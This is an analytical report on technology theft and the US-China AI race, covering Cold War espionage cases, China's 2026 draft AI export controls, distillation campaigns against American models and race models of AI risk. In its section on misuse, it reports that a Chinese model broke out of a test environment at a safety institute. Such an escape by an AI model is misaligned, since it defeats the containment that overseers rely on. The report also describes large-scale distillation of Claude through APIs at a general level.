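American intelligence officers once had a Soviet Lunik, the upper stage of a Moon rocket, to themselves for a night. Finer describes the operation in *The Kidnapping of the Lunik*, a formerly secret CIA article, but does not give its place or date. Popular Science's *The CIA's Bold Kidnapping of a Soviet Spacecraft* dates it to late 1959 or 1960. The Soviets were showing a Lunik in an industrial exhibition that toured several countries. Some American analysts suspected it was real, although a mock-up would have been safer to send. Intelligence officers first got access to it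 for about 24 hours after one show closed, and found a production vehicle missing its engine and most of its electronics. They measured it and estimated its performance, then planned a closer look.

At a later stop the Soviets guarded the exhibits day and night, so the CIA intercepted the Lunik on its way to the railway. A Soviet official at the rail yard ticked off each crate as it arrived, but he could not contact his colleagues at the exhibition. The CIA arranged for the Lunik to be the last load of the day. Once its officers were sure that no Soviet escort was following, they stopped the truck, replaced the driver and took it to a rented salvage yard. The official at the rail yard waited a while and then went to supper.

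Four specialists in factory markings reached the yard at about 7.30 in the evening. They pried up the roof of the crate, took off their shoes to avoid scratching the metal, and removed about 130 bolts to get into the engine compartment. To reach one section they had to cut a wire with a Soviet seal on it, so colleagues made a duplicate seal during the night. The team left at four in the morning, and at seven the checker found the truck waiting for him. Finer knew of no sign that the Soviets ever found out.

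Soviet secrecy failed because one telephone line was missing and the Soviets wanted to show off their technology abroad. The case is good evidence that closed societies can be robbed. They may be hard to spy on at home, but they can still lose technology they send abroad.

This case is weaker evidence that followers steal to catch up. The CIA learned from the markings who had probably made the vehicle, that it was the fifth of its kind, and which three companies had supplied electrical parts. That information would help with estimating how many rockets the Soviet Union could build, but not with building one. The team also took two electrical couplings home for analysis, but Finer describes no American rocket that benefited. A country that was ahead might have wanted the same information about a rival's missiles.

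The United States took the lead in the 1960s and landed people on the Moon in 1969. Soviet engineers working on their own space shuttle, Buran, later studied American documents about the Space Shuttle. NASA had published many of these, so the follower could again learn much from the leader without stealing. The American lead in space gave Soviet spies more to look for, but they had been taking American technology since the 1940s, when they got hold of designs for the atomic bomb.

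### The theft that memory chips didn't bring

In June 1982 the FBI revealed that employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric had paid undercover agents for stolen IBM documents. Hitachi pleaded guilty the following year. Within a few years Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips. The known American response was quite different from the theft that a simple reading of the positional explanation would imply.

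The IBM documents were about mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments relied on, and IBM still led in those. Japanese companies were already strong in memory chips. Hewlett-Packard said in 1980 that chips from its Japanese suppliers failed much less often than those from its American ones. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, and in 1985 Intel stopped making its main type of memory chip. So the 1982 theft itself fits the positional explanation if mainframes and memory chips count as separate layers, but what Americans did next is harder to fit.

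The US government turned to trade policy, and in a 1986 agreement Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to buy more foreign ones. The following year, a group of American companies started SEMATECH, a research consortium, to improve their chip manufacturing. The federal government provided about half of the consortium's funding. Texas Instruments sued Japanese chipmakers over its patents. Motorola shared its knowledge of microprocessors, the chips that run programs, with Toshiba in exchange for Toshiba's memory technology.

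No American campaign to steal chip designs is publicly known, but a secret one might have left no public trace, so this is only moderate evidence that none took place. American spies did take an interest in Japan's economy. Newspapers reported in 1995 that the CIA had listened in on Japanese officials during negotiations about the car trade. That would have helped American negotiators, but it wouldn't have helped American companies make better chips.

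One possible reason for the restraint is that stealing designs wouldn't have helped much. Japan's advantage was largely in manufacturing, which depended on clean factories, good equipment and thousands of careful habits, none of which a spy could easily copy. In the formula, s would have been small even though the gap was real.

Japanese companies may also have been hard to steal from, as the security explanation would suggest, but a later case makes this less convincing. Toshiba accused the South Korean company SK Hynix of obtaining secrets about flash memory, the kind used in phones, through a former employee of SanDisk, Toshiba's American partner. SK Hynix paid $278 million to settle in 2014. By then, at least, a competitor could evidently get Japanese memory technology through a Japanese company's partner.

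The most likely reason is that the United States had better options than theft. It was Japan's most important export market and its military protector, so it could threaten tariffs and expect Tokyo to negotiate. Its companies had patents and microprocessor designs to trade. The formula compares theft with doing nothing, but the follower should compare it with the next best way of catching up. In the earlier example, a follower six months behind made 10 by stealing from a weakly defended target. Suppose it could license the same technology for 15. It would then save three months for certain, worth 30, and come out 15 ahead, which is 5 more than it made from theft.

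This weakens any prediction that Americans would steal from China as soon as they fell behind, but less than it might seem to, because the United States would have far less leverage over China than it had over an ally that depended on it for defence. Chinese companies already lack some of these options. Anthropic refuses to sell to them, which makes dishonest ways of getting Claude's answers more attractive.

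### What four chosen cases can show

| Technology | Leader and follower | How guarded the leader was | What the follower took | After the lead changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile and other machinery | Britain, then the United States in some machinery | Severe laws, weak enforcement | Workers, plans and smuggled machines | Britain inspected and bought American machines openly |
| Electrical steel | Nippon Steel, POSCO, Baosteel | Unknown, but insiders could leak | Each follower allegedly took from the company ahead | No clear change of lead |
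| Space | Soviet Union, then the United States | Closed at home, exposed abroad | A night's access to a spacecraft, mainly for intelligence | Soviet engineers used American documents, many of them public |
| Memory chips | United States, then Japan | Unclear | IBM secrets, but about mainframes | Trade pressure, joint research and licensing, with no known theft campaign |

No leader in these cases stole technology to build with in a layer where it was already ahead. Followers usually learned from whoever was in front, even when the leader had harsh laws or a secretive government. This favours the positional explanation. But followers stole only some of the time, and after the lead changed they mostly used open methods, so the direction of learning reversed more reliably than the direction of theft.

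These cases are far from a random sample, which limits how much weight they deserve. Slater, Lowell and the Lunik are famous because they make good stories about an underdog outwitting a stronger rival. We rarely hear about followers who stole nothing, or leaders who stole from a weaker competitor and found nothing useful. If the lead in a technology had changed hands twenty times and the direction of theft had reversed in only five of them, someone looking for support could still cite five excellent examples.

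Including memory chips, which fit the pattern badly, reduces this bias somewhat, but one such case doesn't make the sample fair. The table also contains fewer real tests than it appears to. Neither electrical steel nor the East German case had a clear change of lead, and the Lunik case was mostly intelligence gathering. Only in machinery and memory chips did a former leader fall behind and have to decide how to get technology from its successor. In both cases, the best-documented response was legal.

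A few cases can disprove a general claim more easily than they can show how often something happens. The Lunik case shows that closed societies can be robbed, and Britain's exports show that harsh penalties can fail to keep technology at home. But even a dozen similar cases couldn't establish how likely Americans would be to steal from China if it led in AI.

A fairer test would start with a list of technologies in which the lead had passed from one country to another, drawn up before anyone looked for thefts. Historians would then search both countries' archives for theft in either direction, and record how else the follower could have got what it wanted. This last step matters most for AI, because the American and Chinese governments are each closing off legal ways for the other country to catch up.

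## How a country's position shapes its security

A country's position probably affects its security, which makes the positional and security explanations harder to tell apart. A follower wants users, and can attract them by giving away models that aren't the best in the world anyway. A leader has more to lose, so it has more reason to keep its work private and guard it well. If so, both countries would change their present habits soon after the lead changed hands.

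Openness and security may change separately, however, since a developer that stops publishing its weights can still be easy to rob.

### How position can lead to theft

Position could affect theft in three ways:

- Position affects theft directly, because a follower saves time by stealing and a leader doesn't.
- Position affects openness, which affects theft. A follower that publishes its models leaves little to steal, while a leader that keeps its best work private leaves rivals to buy it, copy it or steal it.
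- Position affects security, which affects theft. A leader that hardens its defences is more difficult to rob.

Some of these effects raise the risk of theft and others lower it. When a country takes the lead, its rivals gain a motive to steal from it, and they may need to steal what it used to give away. But if the new leader also tightens its security, their attempts will fail more often.

In the earlier example, a follower six months behind gains 10 by stealing from a weakly defended leader but loses 2 if the leader has strong defences. Anyone who assumes a country's security will stay the same after it takes the lead could therefore predict thefts that never happen.

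Comparing the two countries today can't show how strong each effect is, because there are more possible causes than cases. American developers keep their best weights private and report many thefts, while Chinese developers publish most of their models and report few. Position could explain these differences, but so could political or business differences that would remain if the other country took the lead.

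It is more useful to follow one government or company over time, or to compare how one government treats technologies in which it leads and those in which it trails, than to compare two equally secure countries. If leading makes a country more secure, comparing equally secure countries leaves out part of the effect of leading. Theft also changes its own causes, since victims tighten their defences and successful thieves narrow the gap.

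### China's draft export controls

ChinaTalk (2026) describes openness as Chinese AI's "secret sauce". Chinese developers gave up revenue by publishing their model weights, but gained trust, recognition and users around the world.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six proposed bans and 17 restrictions among the AI items.

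The restrictions on large models matter most for openness. They cover a model's weights, source code and design, as well as methods for training it and running it faster. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model met any one of three tests.

| Test | What it measures | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | Computing power used | No released model by 20 October; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
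| At least two trillion parameters | Size, counted as the numbers that make up the weights | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models |
| A place in the world's top ten | Rank on performance, use, safety, training efficiency or other measures | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

According to ChinaTalk, the size test matters for China because developers short of chips often build very large models that use only a small part of the network for any one task. Training these models takes fewer operations than their size suggests, so a test based on operations alone would miss them. But a developer could avoid the size test by building a model with just under two trillion parameters.

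The top-ten test is the broadest. Ranking organisations often disagree, and a mediocre model could qualify because many people use it. The test also depends on a model's position relative to others. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the ranking applies at the time of export, so a model could need a licence this year but not next year if ten others have passed it by then. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a Chinese technology site's copy of the ministry's answers to reporters. A government that worried only about dangerous uses would have little reason to relax a control because someone else had built something better.

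The controls wouldn't cover technology that is already public, and companies that release a model openly could get a licence automatically. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. But installing the model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export.

The draft would therefore do little to stop American companies from learning from Chinese models. They could still download any weights Chinese developers released and collect answers from closed models through an API, which is how Chinese companies allegedly distilled Claude. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had considered going further and had discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and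 Z.AI restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing isn't cutting off access now but "is making clear that it can".

### What happened after the draft

One part of the announcement, which took effect immediately, requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it, even if the deal was already under way. ChinaTalk found no such interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks the ministry wants the registration data to help it decide what to license.

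So far the system seems to have let open models through. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. On 17 November Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) did too, though the law firm may have written it before posting it on 3 December. A wait of this length isn't unusual. China proposed its controls on battery technology in January 2025 and adopted them that July.

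Companies had already begun to change what they released. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The draft rule may not have caused all of this, since Alibaba can also earn more from a model that only it can supply. ChinaTalk points out that the draft could even make China more open for a while. Published weights would be exempt, so developers have a reason to release their largest models before the rule becomes final.

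### Stricter rules where China leads

China's earlier controls mostly covered fields in which it was strong. According to ChinaTalk, recent additions to the catalogue were mainly methods for processing and manufacturing rare earths, magnets and battery materials, which other countries depend on China to produce. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so foreign companies that wanted to build a rival industry had good reason to want its methods.

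AI is a less obvious fit, because Chinese models were still roughly six to eight months behind American ones. Officials may be guarding the layers in which China leads, such as open-weight models, or they may expect a wider lead and want the rules ready. The test based on training operations supports the second explanation, since no released Chinese model came close to meeting it. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors said that Beijing was targeting "industries where China holds a growing edge", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

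The draft also covers solar power, which offers a better comparison. Chinese companies have led that industry for years, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer judges that it faces the strictest terms. The solar controls extend to key manufacturing equipment and lack the exemptions and easier licences available for AI. The same ministries issued all these rules on the same day, so differences between countries can't explain why solar gets stricter treatment.

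This is good evidence that position affects openness, but solar also differs from AI in other ways. Much of the know-how in solar is built into machines, and solar companies don't generally give away their factory designs, so an exemption for open releases would have little effect on them.

Chinese state media have come close to arguing that a country's position shapes its security. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites analysts who link the revision to China's shift from importing technology to exporting its own. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told the newspaper that regular updates would stop certain cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". But the ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country.

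A leader may also restrict exports to gain bargaining power over its customers, even when it isn't worried about theft. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that China has suspended its controls on sales of gallium, germanium and several other materials to the United States until 27 January 2027. China can bring them back if relations worsen. Position still matters here, because only a country whose products others need can bargain this way.

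### The case for misuse as the motive

The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) quotes its aim of "ensuring that AI remains under human control". The ministry pointed in particular to AI that writes malicious software and could help attack power grids, military systems or government networks.

A government worried about AI misuse might impose controls while its companies were still behind, because a model doesn't have to be the world's best to cause damage. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

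Concern about misuse explains the proposed ban on AI-driven malicious code well, but it poorly explains the restrictions on memory-chip designs or on the software that links more than 10,000 AI chips. The automatic licences for open releases are hard to reconcile with that concern, or with the idea that Beijing mainly wants to keep its best technology from competitors, because both hackers and competitors can download published weights. The ministries most likely had several aims and didn't want to hurt an industry that has grown by giving its models away.

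The timing can't show which aim came first. As Chinese models improve, they become more dangerous and move closer to the lead, so both worries would grow at once. Officials may not see the two worries as separate. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

### Manus and the sale that China reversed

The Chinese government had already stopped one foreign company from buying AI technology. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China. After the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in May 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Manus didn't seek approval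 from Chinese regulators. Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

The commerce ministry began investigating in January. In March regulators summoned two of the founders to Beijing and later barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the purchase. Manus announced on 11 August that it was becoming independent again, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

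The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* describes the purchase as part of Meta's effort to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Meta was therefore trying to buy what it lacked, as followers with money often do. Manus may have been ahead in AI agents, since Meta called its agent one of the leading ones. The case is thus consistent with the idea that a country guards what it does best. But someone briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that Beijing also wanted to discourage similar deals and build leverage before a summit between Xi and President Trump.

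The October draft would make the next such deal easier to stop, because a foreign takeover of a company that owns a listed technology would need a licence. ChinaTalk notes that moving the company's headquarters abroad would no longer put it beyond Beijing's reach. The travel bans come closer to security in the strict sense, because firewalls can't protect what a founder knows. Britain tried to stop its textile workers from leaving the country for the same reason.

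### Meta's open and closed models

The claim can be tested within one country by looking at Meta, which has changed its release policy several times while staying under American law. Differences between China and the United States can't explain those changes.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online within about a week. That July Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay that Meta could do this because its business wasn't selling access to models. Meta was behind OpenAI at the time, so its openness fits the idea that trailing companies give their work away to gain users.

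Meta's later decisions fit less well. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and in April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Meta hadn't taken the lead in between, and had bought Manus to try to catch up. In August 2026 it released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

A company that is still behind may close its best model because it needs to earn money from it or fears misuse. Alibaba's latest flagship is a Chinese example. Position seems to influence openness, but it doesn't determine it. Chinese developers could stop publishing their best models years before they take the lead.

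### American defences in autumn 2026

The strongest recent evidence of a leader strengthening its security comes from American developers. In September, Anthropic reported almost 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns, and in October it described stronger defences.

Safeguards against distillation seem to have slowed Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story based on anonymous sources and published in The Business Times in late November, reported that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source said that better safeguards were partly responsible. Another said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which conflicts with the company's public position that it achieved Kimi K3's performance through changes to the model's design.

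Tom's Hardware's forecast of a nine-month gap combines the effects of the new defences and the loss of rented chips. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires foreign data centres to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), another law firm's guide, says that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get licences.

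The dates help separate the two causes. The chip rule can explain little of the delay that had already happened by November, unless suppliers cut Z.AI off early. Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the source said the chip rule might delay it further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the distillation defences helped cause a delay of a month or two, and the loss of chips could add at least as much again.

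Chips look like the bigger problem for Moonshot. The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It rents the chips it trains on, and a source said that computing power available in China couldn't make up for the loss.

The claim that American hardening has widened the gap is plausible but unproven. Reuters relied on a few people whose figures nobody outside the companies can check. A late release is also an imprecise measure of ability. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November and claimed that it matched models three or four times its size.

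Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distil. All four companies are American and ahead of Moonshot, so position alone can't explain the switch. Weaker defences may have influenced the choice, as the security explanation would predict. But the source also said that Google's and Meta's latest models had become attractive to learn from, so quality mattered too.

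### Why a leader may stay exposed

Most of the Chinese evidence concerns openness and shows little about security. A licence requirement affects companies that want to send their technology abroad, but it doesn't stop intruders from stealing it.

The American record is even stronger evidence against the claim that leading makes a country secure. American companies led in AI for years before their defences against distillation became strong enough to slow competitors. Google failed for a year to stop Linwei Ding. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. In his 2024 essay defending open models, Zuckerberg argued that closing them wouldn't keep them from China, because most technology companies were far from able to stop a determined spy.

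A company may delay improving its security even when it knows it has a lot to lose, because security checks slow its researchers while its American competitors keep releasing models. It also pays the full cost of better security, while other companies and the country share the benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI acted once they could see large-scale copying on their own services, which suggests that theft, or noticing it, prompts a leader to improve its security more reliably than being ahead does.

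A leader also loses customers when it restricts access to its models. According to PBS News, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions were later lifted.

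## Stealing and hardening after a change of lead or at parity

China could overtake the United States without Chinese developers becoming any easier to steal from, and American developers could become much harder to steal from while still ahead. Varying the lead and the defences separately in the formula for the return to theft shows each country's incentive to steal in each case.

### Exchanging the lead, the defences or both

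Suppose the security explanation is right about today's defences, so that a thief succeeds 60% of the time against American developers and 20% of the time against Chinese ones. The United States leads by six months. As before, a successful theft closes half the gap, a month is worth 10 and an attempt costs 8.

| What changes | Chinese return | American return | Who steals to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
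| Nothing | 10 | −8 | China |
| Only the lead | −8 | −2 | Nobody |
| Only the defences | −2 | −8 | Nobody |
| Both | −8 | 10 | The United States |

Theft would reverse completely only if both the lead and the security advantage changed sides. If China took the lead and security on both sides stayed the same, Americans would have a motive to steal but would probably fail. Chinese thieves would still have a good chance of succeeding, but they would have nothing to gain. Theft from American developers would therefore stop, as the positional explanation implies, but the security explanation would be right that theft in the other direction wouldn't replace it.

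American intelligence agencies might try to improve poor odds. The NSA got into Huawei's email and source code, and a Chinese lead in AI would give it a reason to make a similar effort. If that effort raised the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4 at no extra cost, the American return would rise from −2 to 4. If the extra effort cost more than 4, the return would be negative again. Even with a positive return, an average American attempt would save 1.2 months, compared with 1.8 months for a Chinese attempt today. If China led, the United States could therefore steal less than China does now.

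All of this assumes that a thief's chance of success against Chinese AI developers is 0.2. Hardly anyone outside China knows how well those developers guard their secrets. If the chance is really 0.6, a Chinese lead would be enough by itself to reverse the one-sided theft, with the United States stealing from China.

Low-cost copying would also switch direction more readily than break-ins, because at a cost of 1 it would be worthwhile for an American follower even against strong Chinese defences.

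### What would differ with the United States behind

An American follower would have far more chips than China has today. Saif Khan told Bloomberg Businessweek, in the article republished by El Financiero, that the United States has about ten times China's computing power, and that perfectly enforced export controls would make the difference ten times larger. Stolen weights might be worth more to the United States than to the Chinese company that trained them, because Americans could run many more copies. If extra chips let a thief close three-quarters of the gap instead of half, the return against strong Chinese defences would rise from −2 to 1.

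But chips also help a follower catch up without stealing. If they let American developers match China's work in four months instead of six, theft would save less time, and the return would fall back to −2. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, but it probably depends on why China was ahead. If Chinese researchers had kept a method secret, more chips would do little to help American developers find it themselves, but would help them a great deal in using it once they had stolen it.

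American AI developers are also competing private companies, so an agency that stole a training recipe would have to decide who got it. Giving it to one company would anger the others, and giving it to any of them would break the American rule against stealing for commercial advantage. A company that received it would risk lawsuits, and its own staff might expose it. If these risks raised the cost of an attempt from 8 to 13, even the agency with a 40% chance of success would expect to lose 1.

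The evidence that the Chinese state directs its companies' thefts is mixed. The American agencies' September advisory alleged only that the Chinese government was probably aware of distillation. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by an American cybersecurity company, described hackers working in China's interests as a mixture of soldiers, officials, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and said the state probably did not direct them all to the same degree.

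The biggest difference may be lawful access, because Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their best models. If they kept doing so after taking the lead, Americans could download much of what a thief would want. If the published weights closed four months of a six-month American lag, theft could help only with the remaining two, and it would return −2 even against weak defences.

### How Americans already use Chinese models

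The United States trails China in open-weight models, which gives some indication of how Americans act when they are behind. They mostly download and use the Chinese models.

Tom Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August, 60% of the tokens in its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, where developers share models. Developers have also built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. Both sites attract people who like to choose their own model. Among consumer AI apps, ChatGPT is still far more popular than its rivals, including the Chinese ones.

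The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China investigated this use for seven months and published their report on 20 November. They questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes some of their findings. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

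Some companies have gone further and trained their own models on top of Chinese ones. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The legal AI company Harvey built its first in-house model on Kimi K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. This is what we would expect from a follower that has a legal way to learn.

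Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up whose AI agents run companies' routine work, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder, Ben Cera, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he would use Anthropic's models if cost weren't a problem. But some users also like Chinese models for reasons other than price. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, said that Kimi K3 seemed "snappier" than Anthropic's more expensive Claude Fable (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*).

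These companies are an imperfect guide to how OpenAI or Google would behave if China had the best models. A delivery company wants something cheap that works and doesn't need to be ahead of Alibaba. The United States also trails in open-weight models partly by choice, since its developers keep their best weights private. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the House committees' remedies include a national programme to build American open-weight models, with "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. If the United States trailed in frontier models as well, it could not catch up by learning from its own companies' models.

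Lawful access to Chinese models may also shrink. China's draft export controls would let Beijing refuse a licence for some models, and Washington is discouraging their use. It banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in October, and the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts. Cursor told the committees it would look into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Sharma points out that a complete ban on downloading them may not be lawful.

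For now, companies that lost access could usually switch to another model, though not always quickly. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. If China led overall, losing access would be much more serious. Americans could no longer save months by downloading Chinese models, so stealing them would become worthwhile.

### Parity in different layers

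The United States and China may reach parity one layer at a time. The House committees argue that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been judged too dangerous for general release.

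Suppose the United States leads by four months in one layer and China leads by four months in another, equally valuable layer. Each country then trails the other in one layer.

| Chance of success | Chinese return | American return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 against both | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 against both | −4 | −4 |
| 0.6 against American developers, 0.2 against Chinese ones | 4 | −4 |

Theft runs in both directions if both countries' developers have weak defences, and stops if both have strong ones. The last row matters most for comparing the two explanations, because the record stays one-sided although neither country leads. At parity, the countries' positions give them the same motive to steal, so any remaining imbalance must have another cause, most obviously security. Parity would therefore test the security explanation better than a Chinese lead would.

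If the countries were level in every layer, stealing would save neither of them any time. Parity wouldn't last long, since one side or the other would keep making discoveries first. But if discoveries came at a constant 10 a month, a one-month gap wouldn't justify a break-in, which against weak defences would bring in 3 discoveries and use up the equivalent of 8.

### When a small theft decides a race

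The value of a month may depend on how close the race is. If the first country to reach some level of AI gains a lasting advantage, a month is worth whatever it adds to a country's chance of getting there first.

Suppose both countries' arrival dates are uncertain, and the gap between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months.

| Follower's gap | Chance of finishing first | Chance after saving a month |
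|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Almost 0% | Still almost 0% |
| 6 months | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| None | 50% | 63% |

Saving a month adds 13 percentage points at parity, about five times the 2.5 points it adds for a side that is six months behind. Stealing one month's worth of code might therefore decide a close race, even though the same theft would barely matter to a distant follower.

This argument depends on the race having a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race must have a clearly defined goal, and that countries don't race to have a large economy in the same sense. The usual candidate for AI is a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else, but they doubt that winning would provide one. If they are right, the country that finished second could catch up later, and a small theft at parity would save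 little more than a month.

Governments might steal anyway if they believed the race had a finish line. Their beliefs about the size of the gap would matter just as much, and at parity each side has reasons to hide how good its technology is. A developer that appears to be ahead attracts thieves, and its rival will work harder if it learns that the race is close. A developer that appears to be behind may lead its rival to spend less on security. American companies often keep their best models in-house, which already makes their true level hard to see.

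Secrecy can also create a motive for theft where none would otherwise exist. Suppose two countries are level in every layer, but each wrongly believes that the other has a four-month lead in something it keeps secret. With a 0.6 chance of success, each expects a return of 4 and breaks in. Both use resources on the theft and find nothing new.

### Two models of close competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

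A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value a team gets from a rival's safe win depends on the enmity between them. If enmity is 1, the rival's win is as bad as a disaster, and if enmity is 0, the team values it as much as its own.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a precaution of 0.5, the follower would overtake it by choosing one below 0.2, because a small chance of a safe win is better than a certain loss. The leader therefore cuts its precaution to 0.3, so that the follower couldn't overtake it even with no precautions. In general, the leader's precaution equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were only 0.5, the same lead would allow a precaution of 0.6.

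This model doesn't include theft, but it implies that theft could be dangerous for both sides. A theft that halved the lead from 0.3 to 0.15 would also halve the leader's precaution and raise the chance of disaster from 70% to 85%.

Knowing more about the rival generally raises the chance of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could be anywhere from 0 to 2, the model's equations put that chance at zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams will also take risks if they are close. At low enmity, when precautions matter more than capability, knowing both can be safer than knowing only one's own.

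In this model, then, spying to learn how close the rival is adds to the danger, and hiding one's own level may reduce it. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

Economists who study ordinary industries start from different assumptions. *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and four colleagues, models two firms that are either level or one step apart. The firm behind has to catch up before it can overtake, either through its own research or sometimes by copying the leader for free. In the model, the competition has no end point, there is no risk of disaster, and firms care only about profit.

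When evenly matched firms compete fiercely, neither earns much, so each has a strong reason to invent something that puts it ahead. A firm that is behind has less reason to try, because catching up only brings it into the same unprofitable competition. Research is therefore most intense between closely matched rivals. The five economists found support for this in British companies' patents, where innovation first rose with competition and then fell. An earlier version of the model, from 2001, implied that a little imitation speeds up an industry's progress by bringing firms level more often, while a lot slows it down because inventions are no longer profitable.

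In both models, a close contest makes rivals try harder, but the models have different implications for hardening. Level rivals will neglect security if it is one more precaution that slows a team down, whereas a firm will guard a new invention carefully if that invention is its only escape from a ruinous contest.

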